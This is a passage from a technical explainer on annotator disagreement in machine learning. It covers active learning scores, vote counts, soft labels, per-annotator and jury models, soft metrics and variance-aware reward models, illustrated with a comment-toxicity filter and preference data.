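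| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis says 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half say 0.95, half say 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Every hypothesis says 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Half say 0.6, half say 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When every hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to each label, the learner is certain that readers are evenly divided. Disagreement about the item is maximal, but a label on it provides no information about which hypothesis is correct, because every hypothesis predicted that label equally well.

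The 0.71 bits is also the drop in the learner's uncertainty about which of the two camps of hypotheses is right. Before the label arrives, the camps are equally probable, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the annotator says "toxic", the camp that gave that label a probability of 0.95 becomes 19 times as probable as the other. The learner now gives that camp a probability of 95%, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty.

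Comment B is closest to the last row, at least for a filter that has seen many jibes at politicians. Such a filter may be able to predict that readers are divided, but not which side is larger. In that case, one more label provides 0.03 bits of information, about 1/25 as much as in the 0.95-or-0.05 case.

A filter that has never seen such jibes could learn much more from comment B, but that is because it starts out knowing so little, and it would learn faster if the annotators agreed. For the filter whose hypotheses put the probability of a "toxic" vote at either 0.95 or 0.05, five "toxic" votes favour the 0.95 hypotheses by 19⁵ to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1. In a 3–2 vote, two votes on each side cancel out, and the odds are only 19 to 1. A 3–2 vote would also strongly suggest that neither group of hypotheses is right, which is useful if the filter has a better hypothesis to turn to.

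The filter's score alone can't distinguish these situations, since the average prediction is 0.5 in three of the four rows. A method that selects items with scores nearest 0.5 will therefore keep picking ones whose labels are as random as a coin flip. Houlsby and colleagues saw this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points, where choosing by entropy alone did poorly. Letting the hypotheses vote doesn't help either, because predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote as evenly as predictions of 0.95 and 0.05, even though a label in the first case provides only 0.0003 bits of information.

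Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that expected gain, as BALD measures it, counts information about the model's parameters even when those parameters don't affect the predictions anyone needs. Suppose the news site's archive includes posts from a defunct gaming forum, full of slang that the site's current readers never use. The hypotheses may differ greatly on those posts, so labels on them would bring a large gain without improving predictions for next week's comments. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring the information a label gives about predictions for the kind of items the model will be used on.

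### Uncertainty that more labels can't remove

Researchers often call the average entropy in the formula "aleatoric" uncertainty and the gain "epistemic" uncertainty. In the usual account, more data removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Once a filter has learned that 40% of readers find comment B toxic, nearly all of its remaining uncertainty about how the next reader will judge it is aleatoric.

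Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that picking items by entropy is unsuitable where people legitimately differ, because high entropy may then be part of the task and not a sign that the model has something to learn. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who first train a model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then request labels where that prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. Comment B would qualify while the filter scores it at 0.04, because the annotators' entropy is 0.97 bits and the filter's is 0.24. Once the filter scores it at 0.4, the two entropies match and this method gives no reason to pay for more labels.

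The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift, however. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or additional features. Suppose comment B's readers belong to two equally large groups, and 70% of one group but only 10% of the other call it toxic. Overall, 40% do, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the filter knows which group a reader belongs to, the average entropy drops by about 0.3 bits, to 0.68. No number of anonymous votes could produce that reduction, so it can be useful to record who the annotators are, as Ivey and colleagues' model requires.

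A model's estimate of its own reducible uncertainty is also unreliable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the BALD score only estimates how much a model's uncertainty will eventually fall, and that the estimate can be far off when there is little data, because the model has to simulate the labels it hasn't seen yet. BALD still chose better training items than plain entropy did in the paper's experiments. The suggested explanation is that BALD tracks fairly well how much the next few labels will change the parameters, which matters more for choosing the next item than the total eventual fall in uncertainty.

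### The price of finding the majority

A site that stores a single label per comment has to determine which label most readers would choose. If a share p of all readers would choose that label, the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators matches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), since either all three or exactly two must choose it.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent observations is to stray far from its expected value, can show how many votes are enough for 95% confidence. By this inequality, the chance that n votes produce the wrong majority is at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). Setting this bound to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²).

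| Share of readers in the majority | Three votes find it | Five votes find it | Votes that guarantee 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 10 |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 150 |

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a more cautious version of the bound, with a factor of 2 in front, which gives 12 and 185 votes. Both versions overestimate the votes needed. An exact calculation gives three in the 90% case and about 65 in the 60% case. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the majority's lead, so a 51–49 item would need about 15,000 by the formula above.

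Instead of using 150 votes to settle one 60–40 comment, the site could collect three votes on each of 50 comments where 90% of readers agree, and get about 97% of those right. If it collects only five votes on the 60–40 comment and stores the majority label, it will store the view held by the minority of readers 32% of the time, and the filter will train on that label.

Vembu and Zilles (2016), in *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, give an item less weight in training the more its annotators disagree, which is the opposite of what advocates of disputed items want. They assume that each item has a true label, that disputed items lie near the boundary between the categories, and that weaker annotators make most of their mistakes there. The user tunes how sharply the weight falls. At one moderate setting, a unanimous item with five votes gets a weight of 0.5 and a 3–2 item gets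 0.08. This makes sense if the splits are errors, but it discards much of the evidence that readers differ.

If 95% of readers agreed about a comment, two or more of five annotators would dissent only about 2% of the time. A 3–2 split is therefore decent evidence that readers are divided, though it barely shows which side is larger. If a filter scores comment B at 0.04, the split is a good reason to raise that score, provided that the training method keeps the split.

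Measuring the size of the division takes more votes. With five annotators, the standard error on a 60–40 share is 22 percentage points. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) studied the related problem of how to divide a budget between items and annotators to tell reliably which of two models is better. They ran simulations based on datasets of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar judgements, with 1 to 500 annotators per item. If the models only had to match the majority label, it was generally better to label more items. If they had to match the range of opinion, adding annotators per item helped more. The usual one to five were often too few, and Korn and Welty say that projects often need more than ten. A related simulation, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also accounted for annotators having similar habits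 from one item to the next. Under one scoring measure, the best number of annotators per item then rose from 40 to 100 for a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. Both results are about testing models, so they don't show how many votes are best for training one.

### Why a near-tie tells more about quality

For preference pairs, there is a stronger mathematical case that items that divide people are informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answer 1 leads answer 2 by d points, an annotator prefers answer 1 with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Fisher information measures how much one comparison reveals about d, based on how sensitive the probability of each outcome is to a small change in d.

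1. Let y be 1 if the annotator picks answer 1, and 0 otherwise. The natural logarithm of the probability of that choice is y ln p + (1 − y) ln (1 − p).
2. When d changes slightly, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate at which the logarithm changes with d therefore simplifies to y − p.
3. Fisher information is the average of the square of that rate. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is p(1 − p).

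The information per comparison is 0.25 at a tie and 0.0475 when p = 0.95, so one comparison between equally good answers gives about as much information as five between answers where 95% of people prefer the same one. Estimating d with a standard error of half a point takes about 16 comparisons near a tie and 84 when p = 0.95. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare judging clearly unequal answers to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is (*Reviving The Classics*).

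This is consistent with the earlier result that a known coin flip provides no information, because Fisher information doesn't account for how certain the current estimate is. If a reward model estimates the lead at zero with a standard deviation of half a point, one comparison provides about 0.04 bits. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a point, the same comparison provides about 0.002 bits, even though the Fisher information, p(1 − p), is 0.25 in both cases. Near-ties are therefore worth comparing only while it is still uncertain that they are near-ties.

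Which pair to label next also depends on whether the aim is to measure the lead or to find the winner. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim only to find the winner. If the plausible leads for one pair run from 1 to 5 points, the lead is very uncertain, but answer 1 almost certainly wins. If they run from −0.2 to 0.4 for another pair, the lead is much less uncertain, but the winner is unclear, so Zhao and Jun would label that pair next. Their theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie. With real ties, the strategy has no natural stopping point because there is no winner to find, and near-ties need many labels for the same reason that 60–40 votes do.

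#### In a trained reward model

A reward model computes scores from features of the answers, such as detail or politeness, rather than estimating a separate lead for every pair, so a comparison is useful if it improves the weights on those features. Shen and colleagues show that, if the score is a weighted sum of features, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference in features (for several features, a matrix of squares and products). With a single feature, two answers that differ by 0.1 and split annotators evenly give 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. Two answers that differ by 2, with 80% of people preferring the same one, give 0.16 × 2² = 0.64, or 256 times as much. Annotators would probably split on two paraphrases of the same answer, but the split would teach the reward model next to nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that labels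 on pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive.

The quantity y − p from the derivation also measures how strongly one label moves the reward model in ordinary training. At a tie, either choice has a strength of 0.5. At p = 0.95, the expected choice has a strength of 0.05 and the surprising one 0.95. Lopsided pairs are uninformative on average because surprises are rare, but a surprise changes the model more than any near-tie, whether it comes from a real gap in the model's knowledge or from a misclick. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a different training method, in which the adjustment after each answer also depends on p(1 − p), so pairs with an uncertain outcome produce stronger updates.

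All of this assumes that the labels come from the people whose preferences the model is meant to learn. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers labels from a language model instead. Suppose this judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to personal ones. Over a normal mix of prompts, the two biases might cancel. But if the pairs with the highest p(1 − p) are mostly coding questions, a reward model trained on them learns that longer answers are better. Choosing pairs this way can make the labels more informative about the judge's preferences but less informative about people's.

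### When everyone agrees on the wrong label

Comment C, about "pigeons" moving into a building, has five "not toxic" votes, so its labels have zero entropy. It can be compared with comment B by how much a perfect correction would improve the filter's predictions. Log loss, a common measure of error, is −log₂ of the probability the filter gave to the answer that turned out to be right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* divides the average loss into the spread of the answers themselves, which no prediction can remove, and an avoidable remainder. Suppose the filter scores both comments at 0.04, and every reader who knows the slur would call comment C toxic.

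| Comment | Readers who call it toxic | Filter's score | Average loss (bits) | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, after the filter has learned the split | 40% | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B, with an overconfident filter | 40% | 0.04 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| C, judged by readers who know the slur | 100% | 0.04 | 4.64 | 0 | 4.64 |

Correcting comment C is worth about five times as much as correcting comment B. For a filter that starts at 0.04, no split comment could be worth as much as C, because the avoidable loss is greatest when everyone disagrees with the filter.

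The site can't find comment C by buying more votes from the same crowd. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the majority vote of a large group comes close to the truth if annotators are right more than half the time on average. If most annotators don't know the slur, they are wrong more than half the time, and 150 votes will only make the wrong label look more certain.

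Expected information gain doesn't find it either. Suppose the filter assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that such comments are about birds, under which a label is "toxic" with probability 0.05, and 1% to the hypothesis that they use a slur, under which that probability is 0.95. The expected gain from a label is only 0.04 bits. Yet if three people who know the slur each label the comment toxic, the probability of the slur hypothesis rises from 1% to 16%, then 78%, then 99%. After the first label, the filter is closer to the truth but less certain which hypothesis is right. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* warns that more data can have this effect on an overconfident model, and that a model can also become more confident while moving further from reality.

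Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. In Young's example, one hidden fact decides the label of every item in region 1, while labels in region 0 are coin flips unrelated to it. A learner that sees only region 0 remains 1 bit uncertain about region 1 even after a million labels, but a single label from region 1 removes that uncertainty. Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that often stands in for the hypotheses above, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Several filters trained on the same crowd's labels could thus all pass comment C with confidence, and the reader's report of C plays the role of a label from region 1.

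How much of the 4.64 bits the site can recover depends on whether the filter can tell when the word is a slur and when it means the bird. If the filter sees only the words, and one in ten comments like C uses the slur, its best option is to score all of them at 0.10. The avoidable loss then falls to 0.05 bits, less than for the overconfident filter on comment B. Most of the value of the reader's report would come from the explanation of where and how people use the word as a slur, and the filter would need some way to use that explanation.

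## Training and scoring models on the spread of labels

If a filter scores comment B at 0.04 but 40% of readers find it toxic, learning the split would reduce the filter's loss by 0.92 bits. Training on the majority label can't achieve this, because that label is "not toxic", which the filter already predicts. Several training methods use the split instead. Some keep only the size of the minority, and others also record who was in it.

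### How a soft label changes training

A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each item and converts it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training compares p with a target t using a loss function, usually cross-entropy:

loss = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln (1 − p).

Each training step moves z a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to z, called the gradient, simplifies to p − t, so training lowers p when it is above t and raises it when it is below t.

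Suppose the filter gives comment B a 90% chance of being *not* toxic, the label that three of the five annotators chose.

- With the hard label, the target is 1 and the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Training raises the 90% further.
- With the soft label, the target is 0.6 and the gradient is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. Training lowers the 90% towards 60%.

The same five votes therefore push the filter in opposite directions, depending on how the site stores them.

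The site can get the same effect as soft labels without computing shares by listing comment B five times, three times as "not toxic" and twice as "toxic". The three "not toxic" copies each have a gradient of −0.1 and the two "toxic" copies each have a gradient of 0.9, so the average is (−0.3 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.3, as before. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues call this repeated labelling in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025). Its main drawback is that it makes the training data larger, a hundred times larger if every item has 100 labels.

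By the same arithmetic, a filter can learn about disagreement even from one label per comment. If the site had thousands of comments like B and asked one random annotator about each, 40% of the labels would be "toxic", and the average gradient would be zero when the filter predicted 40%. If the site instead used the majority label from five annotators, only 32% of the labels would be "toxic". For comments that 10% of readers find toxic, the figure would be under 1%. A filter trained on majority labels can still learn that some kinds of comment divide people, but it will overestimate the larger side's share.

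Soft labels don't record who disagreed, which matters in some datasets. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of tweets about Brexit that three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled for hate speech. Whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three of the other, the immigrants were the ones who saw hate speech. Such a tweet gets a soft label of 0.5, the same as a tweet that two of the immigrants and one of the others labelled as hate speech.

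### Predicting each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that predicts every annotator's label separately. It works in four steps.

1. A shared language model, BERT, converts the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each annotator has a small output layer of their own, which converts those numbers into the probability that this person would call the post hateful.
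3. In training, the loss for a post includes only the people who labelled it. Their errors adjust their own output layers and the shared model, so everyone's predictions benefit from everyone's labels.
4. For a new post, the model predicts all the annotators' labels. The majority of these is its answer, and their spread indicates how much people are likely to disagree.

They tested the per-annotator model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labelling each post. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of posts a model calls hateful that are labelled hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts it finds). Scored against majority labels, the per-annotator model had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Precision was higher (59.0% compared with 49.5%) but recall was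 lower (60.0% compared with 68.8%), so the per-annotator model raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. A site whose priority is catching abuse might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

Without a shared language model, eighteen separate models, each trained on one person's labels, reached only 53.5 and took seven times as long to train.

The spread of the 18 predictions also helped flag likely errors. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, it averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. It matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard uncertainty estimates did, but a model trained just to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well. Site operators who only want to know which comments will divide readers may therefore not need to model individual annotators.

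#### When annotators label few items

The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested their models on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine of those people had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels to the training data, and six had contributed fewer than 100. Annotators marked only 1.6% of posts as expressing fear, so someone with 100 labels would have one or two examples of it, and some output layers had none to learn from. The per-annotator model scored higher than the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, it scored higher on four of six, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

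Excluding annotators who labelled few items loses their views. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead groups annotators into a few clusters, usually three, by how often they agree, and then trains one output or one model per cluster. In its Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another 676, while the smallest of the three clusters had 1,266 labels. The method needs no information about annotators beyond anonymous IDs, but they must have labelled enough of the same items to measure their agreement.

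Belay and colleagues compared the approaches on 15 datasets where they could form clusters. With a separate model for each cluster, clustering beat majority labels on 11 datasets and separate models for each annotator on 11, but beat both on only nine. Some of the largest gains are suspect because the majority-label models had probably failed to train. On Nigerian Pidgin, the majority-label model scored 23.5 on macro F1, the average F1 across categories, and the clustered models scored 51.4. Answering "negative" every time would score about 23.7, because 55% of those tweets are negative. The majority-label models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored almost exactly what a constant answer would. Beating these three models is weak evidence for the value of disagreement. Without those three datasets, clustering beat majority labels on 8 of 12.

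Another solution is to give each annotator an embedding, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. A single network predicts an annotator's label from the comment's numbers and that annotator's embedding. People who label alike end up with similar embeddings, so a few labels can be enough to place someone near others with a similar standard. According to Xu and Jurgens, this approach can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each, which separate outputs can't. Someone with no labels has no embedding. A project can use age, gender or other recorded characteristics instead, but Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a group's average describes each member.

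The 2025 edition of the Learning With Disagreements competition tested such methods on four datasets. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that 15 teams took part. Teams could predict the spread of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The winning team trained a large language model on these datasets and more than 40 others with a lot of disagreement, then put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into the model's prompt. The runners-up used ten earlier labels per person. In the winners' tests, the earlier labels produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. The top three teams all predicted each annotator's label first, then counted those predictions to get the spread.

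How well this worked depended on the dataset. On social media posts labelled for irony by 506 annotators, always guessing the most common label gave an error rate of 31.6%. The winner's error rate was 28.9%, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. On the inference pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. Only four people had labelled those pairs, and the leading systems could also use the annotators' written reasons. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well any system predicts the labels of annotators it hasn't seen.

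### Choosing a jury

When a model can predict how individual annotators would rate a comment, someone has to decide whose ratings count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the person deploying the model make that choice explicitly by assigning the seats on a jury, for example six men and six women, or extra seats for people often targeted by online harassment. The system then fills the seats with randomly drawn annotators, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

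The makeup of the jury can change the decision on comment B. Suppose, as before, that 70% of one group of readers and 10% of another find it toxic. On a jury with six seats for each group, an average of 40% would find it toxic, so the site would leave it up. With nine seats for the first group and three for the second, the average would be (9 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1) / 12 = 55%, and the site would hide it. Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse a decision.

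Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a toxicity filter. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset's mix of annotators would have. These juries changed the filter's decision on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. That comparison somewhat favors the system, because the standard model gives one answer for everyone and so has to be wrong about some people whenever they disagree. But the system also had a smaller error in predicting the combined rating, 0.27 compared with 0.41.

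Jury learning requires a record of who gave each label and of every annotator characteristic used to assign seats. If a group has only a handful of annotators, giving it more seats multiplies the weight of those few people and of any errors in predicting their labels. The method also cannot establish which jury is fair. A site that gives more seats to the people whom abuse targets would make different decisions from one that seats a cross-section of its readers, even with the same model.

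### Scoring a model when people disagree

Most tests compare a model's answer with the majority label, so a model gets no credit for predicting that readers disagree. A filter that scores comment B at 0.04 and one that scores it at 0.40 are both marked fully correct, because both answer "not toxic".

Measured accuracy also has a ceiling on such items. When readers split 60–40, a majority vote of five random annotators matches the larger side only 68% of the time, so a filter that always predicted the larger side's label would be marked wrong on about a third of these comments. Scores that ignore dissenters can also overstate performance. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, once the researchers properly counted labels from people outside the majority.

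Soft metrics compare the model's predicted spread of labels with the annotators' spread. One of the simplest is the soft accuracy that Kurniawan and colleagues propose. For each category, it takes the smaller of the share of annotators who chose that category and the probability the model gave it. It adds these values up for each item, then averages the totals over all items. If annotators agree on every item and the model is always certain, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

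| Filter's toxicity score for comment B | Against the majority label | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | right | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 |
| 0.40 | right | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

A filter that scores the comment at 0.60 gets the majority label wrong, but its score is much closer to the spread of readers' labels than the other filter's 0.04, and it ranks higher on soft accuracy.

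Soft accuracy can slightly favour an overconfident model when items have few labels. Suppose 20% of readers would call each comment toxic, and three annotators label each one. About half of the comments will get no "toxic" votes. A filter that correctly predicts 20% every time has an average soft accuracy of 79.5%, while a filter that predicts 0% gets 80.0%. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because its average is always lowest when the model predicts the true share. The 2023 competition used it as the main score, but the 2025 organisers dropped it because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively in other ways. For some datasets they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the gaps between predicted and observed shares. With two categories, this distance ranks models exactly as soft accuracy does, so it has the same weakness.

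Kurniawan and colleagues checked their metrics against expert opinion. They showed 18 lawyers descriptions of real legal problems with pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied, and asked which prediction was more accurate. They used about 1,200 of these judgements to rank the training methods. A version of soft accuracy for items with several labels was among the metrics whose rankings best matched the lawyers'.

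### Soft labels against majority labels

Researchers have compared models' predictions with the full spread of labels since at least 2019, when Peterson and colleagues did so using cross-entropy. The first Learning With Disagreements competition adopted the approach in 2021. Evidence on whether training on the spread helps was scattered across tasks and methods until Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. The tasks were offensive language, hate speech, misogyny, moral sentiment, natural language inference and legal problems. Kurniawan's team used language models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English data, also a version of LLaMA 3 with 8 billion.

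There were 78 settings, each a combination of dataset, model and metric. Soft labels clearly beat majority labels in 68 of them. Repeated labelling also beat majority labels in 68 settings, though not exactly the same ones. More elaborate methods, including several that trained directly on the soft metrics, generally did no better.

Kurniawan and colleagues list all ten failures of soft labels, and eight of them came from metrics based on the majority label.

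| How they scored the models | Settings | Soft labels clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Against the spread of labels | 52 | 50 (96%) |
| Against the majority label, smaller models | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Against the majority label, LLaMA 3 | 12 | 6 (50%) |

These settings aren't independent, since six of them come from scoring the same predictions in six ways. Still, the table suggests that soft labels almost always help a model predict the spread, as expected, since majority labels leave it out. They are less certain to help a model predict the majority label, and half the time they didn't help the larger model do so. A site that only needs a yes-or-no answer may therefore gain little from soft labels if it uses a large model.

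Repeated labelling sometimes beat soft labels by a wide margin with LLaMA 3, especially on inference pairs with 100 labels each. The two methods have the same average gradient only if the model stays fixed while it goes through all the labels. In practice the model changes after every small batch, so the results can differ. Training longer on soft labels didn't close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from learning one label at a time, but they haven't tested this.

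Keeping every label does not guarantee better results. For each item, one of the 14 methods trained only on the label to which the model already gave the highest probability. It consistently did worse than majority voting on the misogyny data and the inference pairs.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, a small 2026 study, covers the detection of arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, a task where disagreement is hard to avoid. In one tweet, for example, the writer says that someone who mandated a useless vaccine and took away people's rights should go to jail, but leaves out the premise that these actions are wrong. At least three annotators judged each of 1,482 tweets, and their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52. Models trained on soft labels detected such arguments better than models trained on majority labels,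 and the gains were largest on the tweets with the most disagreement.

The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and the gains may not come from the annotators' disagreement. Soft labels add information about which tweets divide people, but they also discourage the model from being too certain about any tweet. A control experiment could shuffle the soft labels among tweets with the same majority label. If the models still did better than those trained on majority labels, the gain would come from the reduced certainty rather than the disagreement.

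### When one score has to cover a divided audience

When annotators split evenly on a preference pair, training a reward model on soft labels pushes the two answers' scores toward a tie. But the split can be even because the answers are nearly identical, or because half the annotators strongly prefer a short answer and half strongly prefer a detailed one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish these cases, so a chatbot trained on those scores can't learn the difference from them.

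Annotators often disagree about preference pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of around 10,000 pairs each. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. Zhang and colleagues then read samples to find the causes, and often found several for one pair. Length or level of detail contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Some annotators may have missed these errors or minded them less than others did.

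Standard reward models largely failed to reflect these splits. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict the annotators' combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators called it a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs. On pairs where annotators had strong but opposite preferences, it was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties.

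Training on every annotator's label made a Bradley–Terry model less confident in general, but according to Zhang and colleagues it still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. When trained on MultiPref's majority labels, the model gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on agreed pairs and 66% on ties. When trained on all the labels, it gave 67% and 58%. A soft label gives the model the correct target for each training pair, but the model must also learn to recognise which new pairs will divide people.

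#### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why more labels can't fully solve the problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's income, mood or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited data, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers, so it depends partly on what those other answers are.

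In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and value leaving the grant out at 1 point and mentioning it at 0. For the other 20%, mentioning it is worth 10 points and leaving it out 0. Mentioning the grant is then worth 2 points to the average user, and leaving it out 0.8. But leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher. A soft label would record the 80/20 split exactly and still favour the answer with the lower average value, because votes don't show how much people care.

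Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They acknowledge that the average gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, so it isn't necessarily the right goal. Annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

#### A mean and a variance for each answer

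Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer, usually a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, then answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

If answer 1's mean is one point higher, it wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 60% of the time when both are 2.8. A 60–40 split can therefore come from a small difference that people judge similarly or a larger one that they judge very differently. Zhang and colleagues' version, trained on all the labels, scored 0.16 higher at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

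Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar model on a dataset with a known source of hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half, but the reward model wasn't given this information. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves, where 1 would mean no hidden context. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated hidden context, even though the model had no information about its source. It is less clear that this method would detect differences in taste, which are subtler than the difference between two sets of instructions.

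They also used the variance to make a reward model more cautious, scoring each answer at the value it would exceed 99% of the time. An answer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores about 0.7, below one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores 1.3. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The mean-and-variance model did so 31% of the time when they used its mean and 20% with the cautious score. For a version that could learn any shape of distribution, the rate fell from 32% to 13%. Both models therefore did better than the standard one on these prompts only with the cautious score. Both were also about 2 percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness.

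#### The 2026 variance-aware model

Means and variances are hard to learn from preference pairs alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves every predicted vote unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect how answers are ranked. But in the models they trained, the mean and standard deviation were also strongly correlated, so the variance added little information beyond the mean.

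They solve this by adding two "anchor" labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. The probabilities of clearing the two bars determine the answer's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If the chances are 98% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only 1.

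Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with split votes and tested them on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table shows the accuracy of models based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The last column covers three versions that differ in the source of their anchor labels.

| Training data and benchmark | One score, majority labels | One score, soft labels | Mean and variance | With anchors |
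|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 75.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 59.5% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 60.7–61.2% |

They also report consistent improvements from the anchors on the fourth dataset, HelpSteer2. The anchors did not help in every case, however. Among models trained on MultiPref, for example, the soft-label model with one score reached 59.3% on PPE-P, while one of the anchored versions reached 58.2%.

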